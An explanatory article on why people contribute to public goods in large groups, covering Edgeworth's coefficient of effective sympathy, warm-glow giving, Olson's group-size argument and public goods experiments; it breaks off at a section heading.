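# Effective sympathy and warm-glow giving: why people contribute in large populations

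## Why contribution in a large group needs explaining

Effective sympathy and warm glow are two explanations of why people give money or effort to causes they share with many others. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth introduced effective sympathy in 1881. It is the weight, usually between 0 and 1, that a person's choices place on someone else's welfare relative to their own. James Andreoni introduced warm glow in papers published between 1988 and 1990. It is the private benefit people get from the act of giving, apart from whatever the gift achieves. Economists looked for such explanations because the usual analysis of shared causes assumes that people are self-interested, and it implies that almost nobody in a large population would contribute.

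That analysis rests on the idea of a public good, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined a good as public for a group if, once one member consumes it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. Police protection and national defence are public goods for a whole country. A parade is a public good for people in the tall buildings along the route but not for those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands, so a good is public only in relation to a particular group. Olson's larger point was that achieving any goal a group shares provides a public good for that group. When a union wins higher wages, for example, workers who never paid their dues get the rise too.

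Charity also fits the definition, though less obviously, because the hungry get the food and the donor doesn't. If a million people want the hungry fed, a meal that one of them pays for gives all of them something they want. In this sense, economists treat charity as a privately provided public good, an approach that Andreoni (2007), in *Charitable Giving*, traces to work of the early 1980s.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each will try to "lay the whole burden on others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two possible outcomes. Sometimes a few people contribute and the rest enjoy the result, so the group gets less of the good than it should. Sometimes everyone waits for everyone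 else and the good is never provided. This is still a free rider problem, although nobody free rides because there is nothing to enjoy.

### Four people and a token

Suppose four people each hold one token. A token is worth 1 to an owner who keeps it. If the owner contributes it to a common pot, each of the four, including the contributor, receives 0.3, for a total of 1.2. Economists call the amount each member receives per unit contributed the marginal per capita return, written *m* here. In this example, *m* is 0.3.

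| Others who contribute | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Keeping the token pays 0.7 more in every row. To predict behaviour from payoffs, an economist also needs a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes a person prefers. For a purely self-interested person, the number depends only on that person's own payoff. A best response is the choice with the highest utility given what everybody else does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, in which every choice is a best response to the others. In the token game, keeping is a self-interested player's best response to anything the others might do, which makes it a dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, all four players keep their tokens and earn 1 each, although they would each have earned 1.2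 if all four had contributed.

The same arithmetic works for a group of any size. Suppose *n* people each have wealth *w*, and each receives *m* for every unit that anyone gives. A person who gives *g* when the gifts total *G* ends up with *w* − *g* + *mG*. The trap exists whenever *m* is below 1 and *mn* is above 1, because each unit given then leaves the giver with less money and the group with more.

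Economists have often run this game with volunteers. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran it over ten rounds, in some cases with groups of four and an *m* of exactly 0.30. In theory, repeating the game does not lead self-interested players to contribute. They have no reason to give in the last round, so giving in the ninth cannot encourage others to give in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet Isaac and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had produced substantial contributions under some conditions and far more free riding under others.

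Keeping one's money is not always the dominant strategy outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police force. I may prefer to let millions of others pay for it, but if there were no police, I might be better off joining a local band of vigilantes. The best response then depends on how much other people already provide, and the more they provide, the less reason anyone has to add to it. Charity is more like this case than like the tokens, since a town's first homeless shelter matters more than its tenth. Models of charity therefore rely on a Nash equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

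### Olson's argument about size

Olson argues that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". A self-interested member who pays the whole cost of a public good will keep buying it only until the extra gain to the group, multiplied by that member's share of the gain, equals the extra cost. The owner of vast estates might save enough from a cut in property tax to pay for the whole campaign, while the owner of a cottage would not. As a group grows, the typical member's share shrinks, so the group falls further short of the amount that would serve it best, and it becomes less likely that any one member, or any handful, will find it worth paying for even a little. Organising costs also rise. In a group of five, the risk that the others will notice and stop paying too can keep a member contributing, but in a group of a million nobody notices when one member stops.

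In the token game, the member's fraction times the group's gain is *m*, so the part of the argument about shrinking shares holds only if *m* falls as *n* rises. Suppose a contributed token always produces 1.2 in total, however many people divide it. Then *m* is 1.2/*n*, which is 0.3 for four people, 0.012 for a hundred and about a millionth for a million. This describes a fixed sum that members must share out, but not a radio broadcast, which is worth as much to each listener when more people tune in. With a broadcast, each person's fraction of the gain falls but the total gain rises in proportion, so *m* stays the same. If *m* is 0.3, each member of a group of a hundred loses 0.7 by contributing a token, just as in a group of four, but the token produces 30 for the group instead of 1.2.

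Olson described a similar case in a footnote. If a good is so cheap that one person would buy it for private use, and millions then join the group at no extra cost, the large group gets the good. But it gets only a tiny fraction of the ideal amount, which grows with every newcomer while the original buyer has no reason to buy more. Olson thought the case empirically trivial, but his critics thought it mattered a great deal. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, list critics from Chamberlin and McGuire in 1974 to Sandler in 1992 who argued that the inverse relation between group size and success depends on members having to divide the benefit. Esteban and Ray added that smaller individual contributions can still make a larger total. In their model of groups that compete for a prize, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members must split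 the prize completely, if each person's cost of effort rises at least as steeply as a quadratic function.

Laboratory evidence supports the distinction between group size and returns. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups did worse when *m* fell with size, but size had no detectable negative effect when *m* was held constant. In later experiments by Isaac and colleagues, groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than small groups. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, this advantage appeared at an *m* of 0.3 and vanished at 0.75.

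The result for the large groups needs some caution, since students there may have given more partly because giving reduced their reward very little. Most players earned up to three points of extra course credit, and the researchers scaled each player's credit to the gap between the highest and lowest earnings open to that player. With an *m* of 0.3 and equal endowments, a student who contributed everything lost about 1.3 points in a group of four but about 0.07 of a point in a group of a hundred, where the range of possible earnings is much wider.

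Olson's claim is therefore sound where returns shrink with group size, and doubtful where they do not. This hardly matters for a self-interested person, who gives nothing in the linear game when *m* is below 1, whether the group has four members or four million.

### What people give

Charitable giving in the United States came to over $260 billion in 2005, about 1.9% of personal income, and Andreoni reports that almost 70% of households gave. Individuals supplied 77% of the money, and foundations, bequests and companies supplied the rest. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) shows that individual giving stayed around 2% of disposable income over the four decades to 2010. *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (Give.org, 2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 1.7%. Much of this money goes to causes with so many supporters that no ordinary gift visibly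 changes the total. Concern for the cause does little to explain these gifts, because Andreoni proved in 1988 that if it were donors' only motive, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew.

Free riding is nonetheless real. Olson's best evidence was that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and provide services that nearly everyone wants. An explanation of giving also has to account for why states need compulsory taxes.

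### Changing what people want

Most remedies for free riding change the rules or payoffs of the game. Taxes make contribution compulsory. Associations offer what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that go only to those who pay, such as the group insurance that the American Legion sells to its veterans. With effective sympathy or warm glow, the game stays the same and the token still returns 0.3 to its owner, but the owner's utility function is different, and so is the best response.

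In the token game, a contributor loses 0.7 and the other three players gain 0.9 between them. Sympathy and warm glow can each explain why someone would contribute, and the resulting behavior looks the same from outside. With sympathy, a person contributes because they put enough weight on the others' gains. With warm glow, they contribute because the satisfaction of having done so is worth more than 0.7 to them, whatever happens to the other three.

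The dictator game, the simplest experiment on generosity, also cannot distinguish concern for the recipient from enjoyment of giving. One player receives some money, say $10, and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Vesterlund, in *Why Do People Give?*, notes that experimenters usually keep everyone anonymous to reduce social pressure. A self-interested dictator keeps the $10. One who hands over $3 may care about the other player or may enjoy being generous. The dictator also can't free ride, because nobody else can give to that recipient.

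Olson doubted both sympathy and warm glow as explanations before either had much of a literature. He argued that unselfishness would not solve the problem, because a rational altruist wants to have some effect. A farmer who cared more for other farmers than for himself still would not cut his output to raise the price for them all, since none of them would notice. Olson compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail, which makes a man look more like a crank than a saint. His argument treats an imperceptible effect as worth nothing, however many people it reaches. Added together, though, these tiny effects can be large, and much of the theory of sympathy depends on which way of counting is right.

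Olson came close to the idea of warm glow in another footnote, where he supposed that people who send small sums to a large national charity might do so for a feeling of "personal moral worth", for respectability or for praise. He thought little of this explanation because no evidence could count against a theory in which every act serves some private satisfaction by definition.

Warm glow can fairly be criticized as a label attached after the fact. The criticism has less force once economists say what the glow depends on, because sympathy and warm glow then imply different reactions to other people's money. Suppose a donor gives $100 a year to a shelter, and the government then taxes the donor $10 and gives that $10 to the shelter. A donor who cares only about what the shelter receives will cut the gift to $90, which leaves both the shelter's total and the donor's remaining money unchanged.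 Economists call this reaction crowd-out, and measure it as the fall in private giving when others or the government give more, as a share of that increase. Here it is 100%. A donor who gives only for the glow gets none from paying a tax, and so goes on giving nearly $100, perhaps a few cents less because of being $10 poorer.

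## Edgeworth's coefficient of effective sympathy

A donor who cares only about what a shelter receives puts some weight on the welfare of the people who sleep there. Edgeworth gave that weight a symbol in a footnote about bargaining in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). The book, which contains almost nothing about charity, tries to bring ethics and economics under the same mathematics by treating both as problems of maximising pleasure. Uemiya, in *F. Y. Edgeworth's "Mathematical Psychics" and Utilitarianism*, recalls that John Maynard Keynes thought it very eccentric, part poetry and part pedantry.

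### Between egoism and utilitarianism

Edgeworth was amending the theory of Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge philosopher whose *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) distinguished two ways of pursuing happiness. In egoistic hedonism, people should seek their own greatest happiness, while in universalistic hedonism, or utilitarianism, they should seek the greatest total happiness, in which each person "counts for one". According to Edgeworth, Sidgwick considered both principles supreme, saw that they conflict, and thought only religion could reconcile them.

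Edgeworth objected that Sidgwick had left out the methods between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism. According to *Mathematical Psychics*, there may be any number of these "impure methods", in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". An appendix describes a temperate region between "the frozen pole of egoism and the tropical expanse of utilitarianism", where Edgeworth thought the typical man of the nineteenth century lived as "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian".

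The fraction doesn't solve Sidgwick's problem of which method is reasonable. A person who gives others a weight of 0.4 has no ready answer to an egoist who asks why it isn't 0, or to a utilitarian who asks why it isn't 1. Edgeworth mainly described how people are, and economists need such a description to predict what people will do.

### The contract curve

The formula itself belongs to a theory of bargaining. Robinson Crusoe wants Friday's labour and offers wages for it. Call Crusoe X and Friday Y, and let P be the utility of X and Π the utility of Y. Both depend on two quantities, the wages (*x*) and the labour (*y*), and neither party can change these without the other's consent. From many combinations of wages and labour, the two could move to another that both prefer. They stop when no further change would help one without hurting the other. Edgeworth called the line of all such stopping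 points the contract curve. In symbols, the curve satisfies

P*ₓ*Π*ᵧ* − P*ᵧ*Π*ₓ* = 0,

where P*ₓ* is the rate at which P rises with *x*, and so on. Geometrically, an indifference curve joins the bargains that one party likes equally, and at each point of the contract curve an indifference curve of X touches one of Y.

At one end of the curve Friday gains nothing from the bargain and would as soon work alone, and at the other end the same is true of Crusoe. Edgeworth called the positions in between deadlock, since every step that pleases one party displeases the other. Self-interest brings the two to the curve but doesn't determine where on it they will settle. Competition does, because the range of possible settlements shrinks towards a point as the number of Crusoes and Fridays free to change partners grows. But Edgeworth expected trade unions and cooperative associations to make competition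 less perfect, and he saw the same indeterminacy in dealings between nations, classes and sexes. He concluded that the world needed a principle of arbitration.

Edgeworth proposed the utilitarian point, the bargain on the curve at which the sum P + Π is greatest. He offered two reasons why the parties might accept it. First, since neither can get their own way and each has about as good a chance of one settlement as of another, they may prefer the certainty of the one settlement with a moral distinction to leaving the choice to chance. The second reason is sympathy. In a footnote, he supposed that the contractors are not entirely "economic" agents, so that X tends to maximise P + λΠ instead of P, where λ is "a coefficient of effective sympathy", and Y similarly tends to maximise Π + μP.

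What happens to the contract curve? Edgeworth answered, without a proof, that it is the old curve "between narrower limits", and that as the coefficients rise it shrinks to the utilitarian point. The claim that the curve itself stays put is easy to check. Putting the new objectives into the condition above, and cancelling, gives

(1 − λμ)(P*ₓ*Π*ᵧ* − P*ᵧ*Π*ₓ*) = 0.

Unless λμ equals 1, this is the same condition as before. A change that raises both P and Π also raises P + λΠ and Π + μP, so two sympathetic people will still leave any bargain that two selfish people would leave. They will also leave some bargains at which selfish people would stay. Near one end of the curve, for example, Crusoe is taking the last of Friday's gain, which is worth much to Friday and little to Crusoe. A sufficiently sympathetic Crusoe would rather give it back.

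### Dividing one unit

An example with numbers makes the narrowing visible. Two people have one unit of money to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each has a utility equal to the square root of their own share, so that an extra penny matters more to the poorer of the two. If X takes *x*, then P = √*x* and Π = √(1 − *x*), and X wants to maximise

√*x* + λ√(1 − *x*).

X does best at the share where X's loss from giving up a little more would equal λ times Y's gain. That gives 1 − *x* = λ²*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + λ²). If Y has the same coefficient, Y would like X to have λ²/(1 + λ²). The two disagree only about divisions between these shares.

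| λ for both people | Share X wants for X | Share Y wants for X | P + Π if X decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

When λ is 0, X and Y disagree over the whole range of possible shares for X, from 0 to 1. When λ is 0.5, they disagree only over shares between 0.2 and 0.8, and both would prefer giving X 0.8 to giving X 0.9. When λ is 1, they agree, since both want to maximise the same sum. Most of the gain in total utility comes well before λ reaches 1. If X decides alone with λ at 0.75, total utility is within about 1% of the utilitarian maximum.

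If the coefficients were above 1, X and Y would disagree again, this time because each would want the other to have the larger share. With coefficients of 2, X wants to keep only 0.2 and Y wants X to have 0.8. Edgeworth stopped at 1, where an agent values another's pleasure as much as their own.

The split at the bottom of the table is equal because the two people have identical utility functions. Edgeworth did not think that real people did. If Y gets twice as much pleasure as X from any given share, the utilitarian point gives X 0.2 and Y 0.8, and a fully sympathetic X will want that division. Edgeworth held that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more means, and supposed that this capacity differed by class and sex.

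### Walking away

Edgeworth's claim that sympathy narrows the limits of settlement depends on what happens when the parties don't agree. Suppose that failure leaves each of them with 0.1 and wastes the rest. Two selfish people will then settle somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If both now acquire a coefficient of 0.25, X will accept as little as 0.06, less than X would get by walking away, because X gives some weight to the 0.94 that goes to Y. The range of possible settlements widens to between 0.06 and 0.94, since a little sympathy can make people readier to accept a poor bargain before it makes them unwilling to impose one. The range falls inside the old limits only when the coefficient passes one third.

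This fits a reading by Levy and Peart (2016) in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. They point out that the textbook "Edgeworth box", in which two people trade fixed stocks of goods, appears nowhere in Edgeworth's writings. His own diagram shows labour traded for wages, and either party can leave. Failed bargaining leads to isolation, which Levy and Peart think sympathy prevents.

Self-interest may also fail to bring people to the utilitarian point when one of them can do better by leaving. Suppose that X can get 0.7 without any agreement, while Y would get nothing. The utilitarian division gives each of them 0.5, so a selfish X will refuse it. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) argues that self-interested people won't agree to the greatest total utility if it leaves one of them worse off than having no contract, and concludes that the settlement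 depends on people being partly altruistic. In this example they needn't be very altruistic, because X prefers the equal division to no deal once λ exceeds about 0.18.

Levy and Peart also find in the footnote an expectation that sympathy will be mutual. Part of their evidence is that Edgeworth borrowed "catallactics", a word for the science of exchange, from Richard Whately, and its Greek root carries a sense of reciprocity. They also rely on the phrase "of course" in Edgeworth's sentence about Y. But there "of course" belongs to the remark that Y won't be thinking of X while "rushing to self-gratification", so it is weak support. The mathematics doesn't require reciprocity either, since λ and μ are separate numbers. If X has a coefficient of 0.5 and Y has none, the disputed range runs from 0 to 0.8, and all of the narrowing is to X's disadvantage.

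### In a calm moment

Each time Edgeworth introduced the fraction, he specified that people weigh others' happiness this way "in a calm moment", or a "cool" one, or a "calm, effective" one. This condition makes λ the rate at which a person would, on reflection, trade their own welfare for someone else's. It needn't correspond to any feeling they have at the time.

The appendix explains this through what Sidgwick called the self-limitation of a method. A convinced utilitarian may follow self-interest for long periods, having judged that this serves the general good better than constant attention to it. Herbert Spencer, the evolutionary philosopher, had argued against utilitarianism by praising the self-indulgent man who has smiles and jokes for his wife. Edgeworth replied that an intelligent utilitarian would cultivate the same relaxation. Similarly, a candidate with an hour to prove a theorem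 does well to think about other theorems instead of staring at the conclusion, though the proof is still the goal. The test of a pure utilitarian is whether, once the choice has been pointed out and they have had time to collect themselves, they would deliberately sacrifice their own greatest happiness to that of others.

The word "effective" probably carries the same idea. In defining competition, Edgeworth counted as competitors in an auction those who are "effectively willing" to bid more, which excludes people who merely wish they could. Effective sympathy is likewise sympathy that leads to action. Someone who weeps over a stranger's misfortune may have a λ of nearly zero, while someone who feels little but gives away a tenth of every salary has a fairly large one. The drawback is that an observer can learn little about λ from impulsive behaviour, because Edgeworth could always reply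 that the moment was not calm. He described no way of measuring the coefficient.

### Social distance

In the appendix, Edgeworth also lets the weight vary from one recipient to another. To turn the utilitarian total into the total that an ordinary person pursues, he multiplied every pleasure except the agent's own by a fraction, "a factor doubtless diminishing with what may be called the social distance" between the agent and the recipient. So λ describes a pair of people, and the same person can have a different λ for each recipient.

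In the square-root example, the amount that X would willingly give falls faster than the weight. An X who weighs a daughter at 0.9 would give her about 45% of the money. A neighbour with a weight of 0.5 would get 20%, and a stranger with a weight of 0.1 would get 1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one kind of motive can explain both generosity to family and near indifference to strangers.

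Edgeworth gave no function for the decline and no measure of distance, and he supported the claim only with the word "doubtless". Baccini quotes a passage from his earlier book, *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877), in which he imagined a soul drawn by the pleasures of all other souls, with an attraction "not varying with the social distance". That soul is the pure utilitarian. The passage treats sympathy like a force between bodies, which for ordinary people weakens as the bodies move apart. In the 1881 footnote, Edgeworth also thought that people already bargain with sympathy in domestic matters and might "one day perhaps" do so in politics.

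### The first principle of economics

Edgeworth is better known for stating, as the starting point of economics, that people are "actuated only by self-interest". This statement is on the same page as his remark about impure methods, and the two are compatible because he meant the principle as a simplification. In a note to the statement, he described the principle as sufficient for "these tentative studies". In another note, in the discussion of arbitration, he allowed the "economic man" a slight swerve from the straight line of self-interest and said that economists already assumed such a swerve.

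Baccini draws a stronger conclusion, that Edgeworth used at least three models of a person and chose between them according to the problem. For perfect competition, where the outcome is determinate, he needed only purely self-interested agents. For bargaining, he needed agents who are partly self-interested and partly altruistic. When he asked how to distribute wealth for the greatest happiness, he treated people as receivers of pleasure who make no choices. This account agrees well with the text, so the self-interest principle is not evidence that Edgeworth thought sympathy was rare. In some places he did doubt its strength, and wondered whether moral considerations could have any appreciable force in war and trade against the "controlless core" of human selfishness. But he thought that near the contract curve, where the two parties' self-interests cancel out, even weak sympathy might become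 noticeable, as faint magnetic forces do once the earth's magnetism is neutralised.

### Where the sympathy comes from

The formula takes λ as given, but Baccini's reconstruction shows that Edgeworth had wanted to explain it. In his 1877 book he proposed that physiology could discover the "cerebral cause" of actions that aim at the pleasure of others. He also wanted pleasure and pain to lie behind all conduct, and a person who makes a sacrifice for someone else seems to be an exception. To account for such sacrifices, he distinguished the experience that individuals store in their nervous systems over their own lives from the experience they inherit from the species, an idea he took from Spencer. An unselfish act that brings the agent no pleasure could then still be caused by the pleasures and pains of ancestors.

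Edgeworth also argued that among impulses that do not aim at one's own pleasure, only the impulse towards the happiness of others is rational. He expected it to strengthen as humanity evolved. He thought a few clever and morally serious people already desired universal happiness, and that others would come closer to doing so over time without quite getting there. On this view, a λ between 0 and 1 is a stage in a long development.

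Baccini argues that the same evolutionary scheme underlies Edgeworth's ranking of people by their capacity for pleasure, and that it was there from his first book, whereas the historian Peter Newman had seen it as a later corruption. The dispute matters more for judging Edgeworth's utilitarianism than for the coefficient. Someone can maximise P + λΠ whether the weight λ comes from ancestral experience, upbringing or religion, and the algebra of the contract curve is the same in each case. Edgeworth had no physiological evidence for his own explanation of the weight, but he hoped physiologists would find some.

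### Comparing two people's pleasures

Adding λΠ to P assumes that two people's pleasures can be measured in the same unit. Edgeworth accepted this and proposed a unit, the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive, which he took to have the same value whoever feels it. He granted that this was an axiom nobody could prove and that we can only infer other people's pleasures, but he thought that more observations could make up for the lower accuracy of these inferences.

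William Stanley Jevons, another founder of mathematical economics, had already denied that any such comparison was possible. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in 1871, in a passage that Levy and Peart use for their title. He was partly right, because if an economist doubles the scale on which Π is expressed, λ must halve for X to go on making the same choices, so "a coefficient of 0.5" means nothing until somebody has fixed the scales. Levy and Peart answer that people constantly compare their own welfare with other people's, and that doing so is no more a scientific claim than choosing apples over tangerines. This seems right as a description of behavior, since an economist can record that X weighs another person's welfare against X's own, and at what rate, without endorsing the comparison.

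Economists nevertheless moved away from Edgeworth on this point. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of value on the work of Vilfredo Pareto, who needed only each person's ranking of outcomes, not measurable utility. Levy and Peart think that economists dropped sympathy and the expectation of reciprocity along with measurable utility. Joseph Schumpeter thought that one could remove the utilitarianism from Edgeworth's economics without affecting its scientific content. Baccini replies that removing it "kills the patient", since Edgeworth did not believe that the remaining tools could solve the problems of bargaining and welfare by themselves.

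The economist David Collard returned to the neglected part in June 1975, with a six-page article in the *Economic Journal* called *Edgeworth's Propositions on Altruism*. Unselfishness was becoming a respectable subject for economists, and the first collection of essays on altruism came out the same year. Uemiya places the article first in a line of studies that approach Edgeworth's arbitration argument through his utilitarianism. One of them, by Nakano in 1995, separates two defences of the utilitarian point, one from choice under uncertainty and the other from altruism. Several later commentators, including John Creedy, have concentrated on uncertainty, which requires no sympathy. Collard's title names the defence from altruism, which is the one relevant to giving.

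### What the formula leaves open

Edgeworth wrote P + λΠ for two contractors bargaining with each other. Each can see what the other gains, and neither can get anything without the other's consent. A person who gives to a national charity, by contrast, may be one of a million donors helping as many beneficiaries. The appendix weights every other person's pleasure by a fraction, which implies a sum over many people, but Edgeworth never used that sum to ask who would pay for something that everyone enjoys.

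The weight also applies to the other person's welfare, whatever its source, and Edgeworth's formula has no term for a warm glow. In the square-root example, if X owns the whole unit, Y has nothing and λ is 0.5, X gives Y 0.2. If a stranger gives Y 0.2 first, X adds only 0.04, which leaves X with 0.96 and Y with 0.24, the same four-to-one division as before. Four fifths of the stranger's gift has in effect gone to X.

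## Sympathy for many people at once

The sum over many people that Edgeworth left unused is easy to write down. Let *π* be the money that a person in a group of *n* ends up with. Each person's objective is then

own *π* + λ × (the sum of everyone else's *π*).

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, used this objective to study laboratory games and credited it to Edgeworth. The objective gives everyone else the same weight and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each of them.

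### How much sympathy it takes

In the token game, a contributor counts their own *m* in full and the *m* that goes to each of the *n* − 1 others as λ*m*. Contributing a token pays when *m* + λ(*n* − 1)*m* is at least 1, which means

λ ≥ (1 − *m*) / ((*n* − 1)*m*).

The numerator is the contributor's own loss, and the denominator is the others' combined gain. With four people and an *m* of 0.3, λ must be at least 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The condition does not depend on what other people contribute, so giving everything is a dominant strategy for anyone whose λ is above the threshold, and keeping everything is a dominant strategy for anyone whose λ is below it.

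| People in the group | Threshold if *m* stays at 0.3 | Threshold if *m* = 1.2/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.060 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000023 | 0.83 |

The middle column shows the case of the radio broadcast. In a group of a hundred, a token costs its contributor 0.7 and gives the others 29.7 in total, so contributing is worthwhile for anyone who gives each stranger a fortieth of the weight they give themselves. The same degree of sympathy has more effect in a larger group.

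In the right-hand column the members split a fixed return of 1.2, and the threshold rises slightly as the group grows. In general, if a unit always produces *R* in total, the threshold approaches 1/*R* as the group grows. Giving a dollar that does ten dollars' worth of good requires a λ of about 0.1, however many people share the benefit. If the dollar does only $1.20 worth of good, the required λ is 0.83, which is close to valuing strangers as much as oneself.

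Edgeworth and Olson disagree about gains too small for anyone to notice. Olson's altruist ignores them, while Edgeworth's adds them up. But if a contributed token returns a total of 1.2 to a group of a million, Edgeworth's altruist still keeps it unless λ is at least 0.83, so for most people the two ways of counting lead to the same choice. Whether people really do add up small gains matters a great deal when the total return is large, as it may be for a vaccine or a famine relief fund, because the two ways of counting then lead to different choices.

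### Weights that fall with distance

Using a single λ for everyone contradicts Edgeworth's remark that sympathy diminishes with social distance. If the weights differ, the condition applies to their sum. With an *m* of 0.3, the weights a person puts on all the other members must add up to at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

If a person gives everyone else a weight of 0.1, the weights add up to more than 2.33 once there are 24 others. Suppose instead that the *j*-th nearest person gets a weight of 0.2/*j*², so that the nearest gets 0.2, the second 0.05 and the tenth 0.002. However many people join, these weights never add up to more than 0.33, so the person never contributes unless *m* is above about 0.75. If the weights fall more slowly, as 0.2/*j*, their sum grows without limit, but it takes about 65,000 others to reach 2.33.

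In a very large population, whether people contribute depends on how much they care about those furthest from them. Someone who gives every stranger a weight of 0.001 will contribute once there are about 2,300 strangers in the group. Someone whose concern fades to zero with distance may never contribute, however warmly they feel towards their friends. Edgeworth did not say which of these he had in mind. Laboratory experiments cannot show which describes people better, because the other players are usually anonymous students, all at about the same distance.

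### When each extra dollar does less good

Tokens return the same amount however many people have already contributed. Most real goods do not, so suppose that each person values the good at β ln *G*, where β is a constant. One more dollar then raises each person's benefit by β/*G*, which shrinks as the total grows. A sympathetic person keeps giving until that dollar's benefit, counted in full for themselves and at λ for everyone else, has fallen to 1. That gives

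*G* = β(1 + λ(*n* − 1)).

Dividing by *n* shows that the average gift tends to βλ as the group grows. If β is $100 and λ is 0.1, the average gift is $32.50 in a group of four, $10.90 in a group of a hundred and $10.00 in a group of a million. Selfish people would give $100 in total in a group of any size, while full utilitarians would give $100 each. In a large group, sympathy therefore keeps the average gift close to a fraction λ of the ideal, whereas under self-interest it would fall towards zero.

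The result depends on every newcomer enjoying the good. If the beneficiaries are a fixed group, say a thousand people in a shelter, outside donors want to provide 1,000βλ in total, or $10,000 with the same numbers. A thousand donors would give $10 each on average, and a million would give one cent each. Real causes fall between these cases, since a country with ten times as many potential donors usually has more people in need as well.

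The logarithm also matters, because if marginal benefits fall faster than a logarithm's, the average gift shrinks towards zero as the population grows, even when everybody benefits. Anderson and colleagues analysed a game in which the benefit from the public good rises and then levels off, and cited an experiment by Susan Laury and others that used it. Doubling the group from five people to ten raised the total and lowered the average gift, as sympathy implies. But Anderson and colleagues showed that random mistakes by selfish players would have had the same two effects.

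Another difficulty arises when people have different values of λ. Suppose one person has a λ of 0.1 and everyone else has 0.05. The others want a smaller total than the first person does, so the first person pays for everything until their money runs out. Sympathy for large numbers can therefore explain a large total, but not why millions of people give a little each.

### Groups of up to a hundred

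The linear game is useful because each person's choice depends only on *m*, *n* and λ, and experimenters can set the first two. Isaac and colleagues set them in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. In each of ten rounds, every student divided 50 tokens, worth a cent each, between a private account and a group account. Most groups played over several days by logging on to a computer network, and the software entered a contribution of zero for anyone who failed to log in.

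The larger groups' advantage at an *m* of 0.3 fits the threshold, which at that *m* falls from 0.78 to 0.024 as groups grow. The advantage was not only a result of the extra-credit rewards. Isaac and colleagues also ran three groups of 40 for cash, at a cost of more than $900 per group, and these gave even more than the groups playing for credit.

Another set of experiments comes close to the right-hand column of the table. Seven groups of 40 had an *m* of 0.03, so each token produced 1.2 in total, the same as for four people at 0.3. The thresholds are 0.83 for the groups of 40 and 0.78 for the groups of four. Contributions in the groups of 40 fell to the low levels that Isaac and colleagues had seen in small groups at 0.3. The one group of 40 that played for cash gave nothing in the last round.

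At an *m* of 0.75, group size made no difference to giving, even though the threshold falls from an already low 0.11 for four people to 0.003 for a hundred. If everyone had the same small λ, giving should have jumped at some group size in between. The result makes sense if λ varies from person to person and few people have a value between 0.003 and 0.11, but nobody has measured that directly.

Isaac and colleagues proposed instead that players contribute to signal that they are willing to cooperate, and that they think the signal more likely to work when they need less from each of the others. They calculated how much the others would each have to contribute, on average, per token that a player gives, to leave that player no worse off than if nobody gave anything. For an *m* of 0.3, this is 0.778 tokens in a group of four, 0.259 in a group of ten, 0.060 in a group of 40 and 0.023 in a group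 of a hundred. These amounts equal the sympathy thresholds because the formula is the same. Comparing groups of different sizes therefore cannot separate the two explanations, since both rank the groups in the same order.

The timing of contributions gives some evidence on whether people give out of sympathy or to send signals. In two groups of ten that played for 40 rounds, giving fell from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%, and in one group that played for 60 rounds it fell from 51% to 19.2%. It fell more slowly the longer the game was going to last. This favours signalling, because a person with a fixed λ would give the same in every round, while a person sending signals would stop as the end approached. But signalling has no purpose in the last round, so it doesn't explain why 15 to 20% of students in the groups of a hundred gave everything in round ten, when nearly two fifths gave nothing.

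Selfish players might also cooperate more in bigger groups if the game had no known end. In *A Model of Dynamic Public Goods Contribution*, Wang and Zudenkova (2013) suppose that each member is able to contribute in a given period only with some probability. An able member contributes today to keep the group cooperating, because that member may be unable to contribute tomorrow and will then need the others. A larger group provides better insurance, but it also makes cheating safer, since the others notice a missing contribution only if nobody else was able to contribute. If each person is able half the time, the chance of being noticed is one in eight for a group of four and one in 512 for a group of ten. Cooperation is therefore easiest in groups of medium size. The model may suit online communities, but it cannot explain contributions in the last round of a game announced to have ten.

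### Do people add up the benefits?

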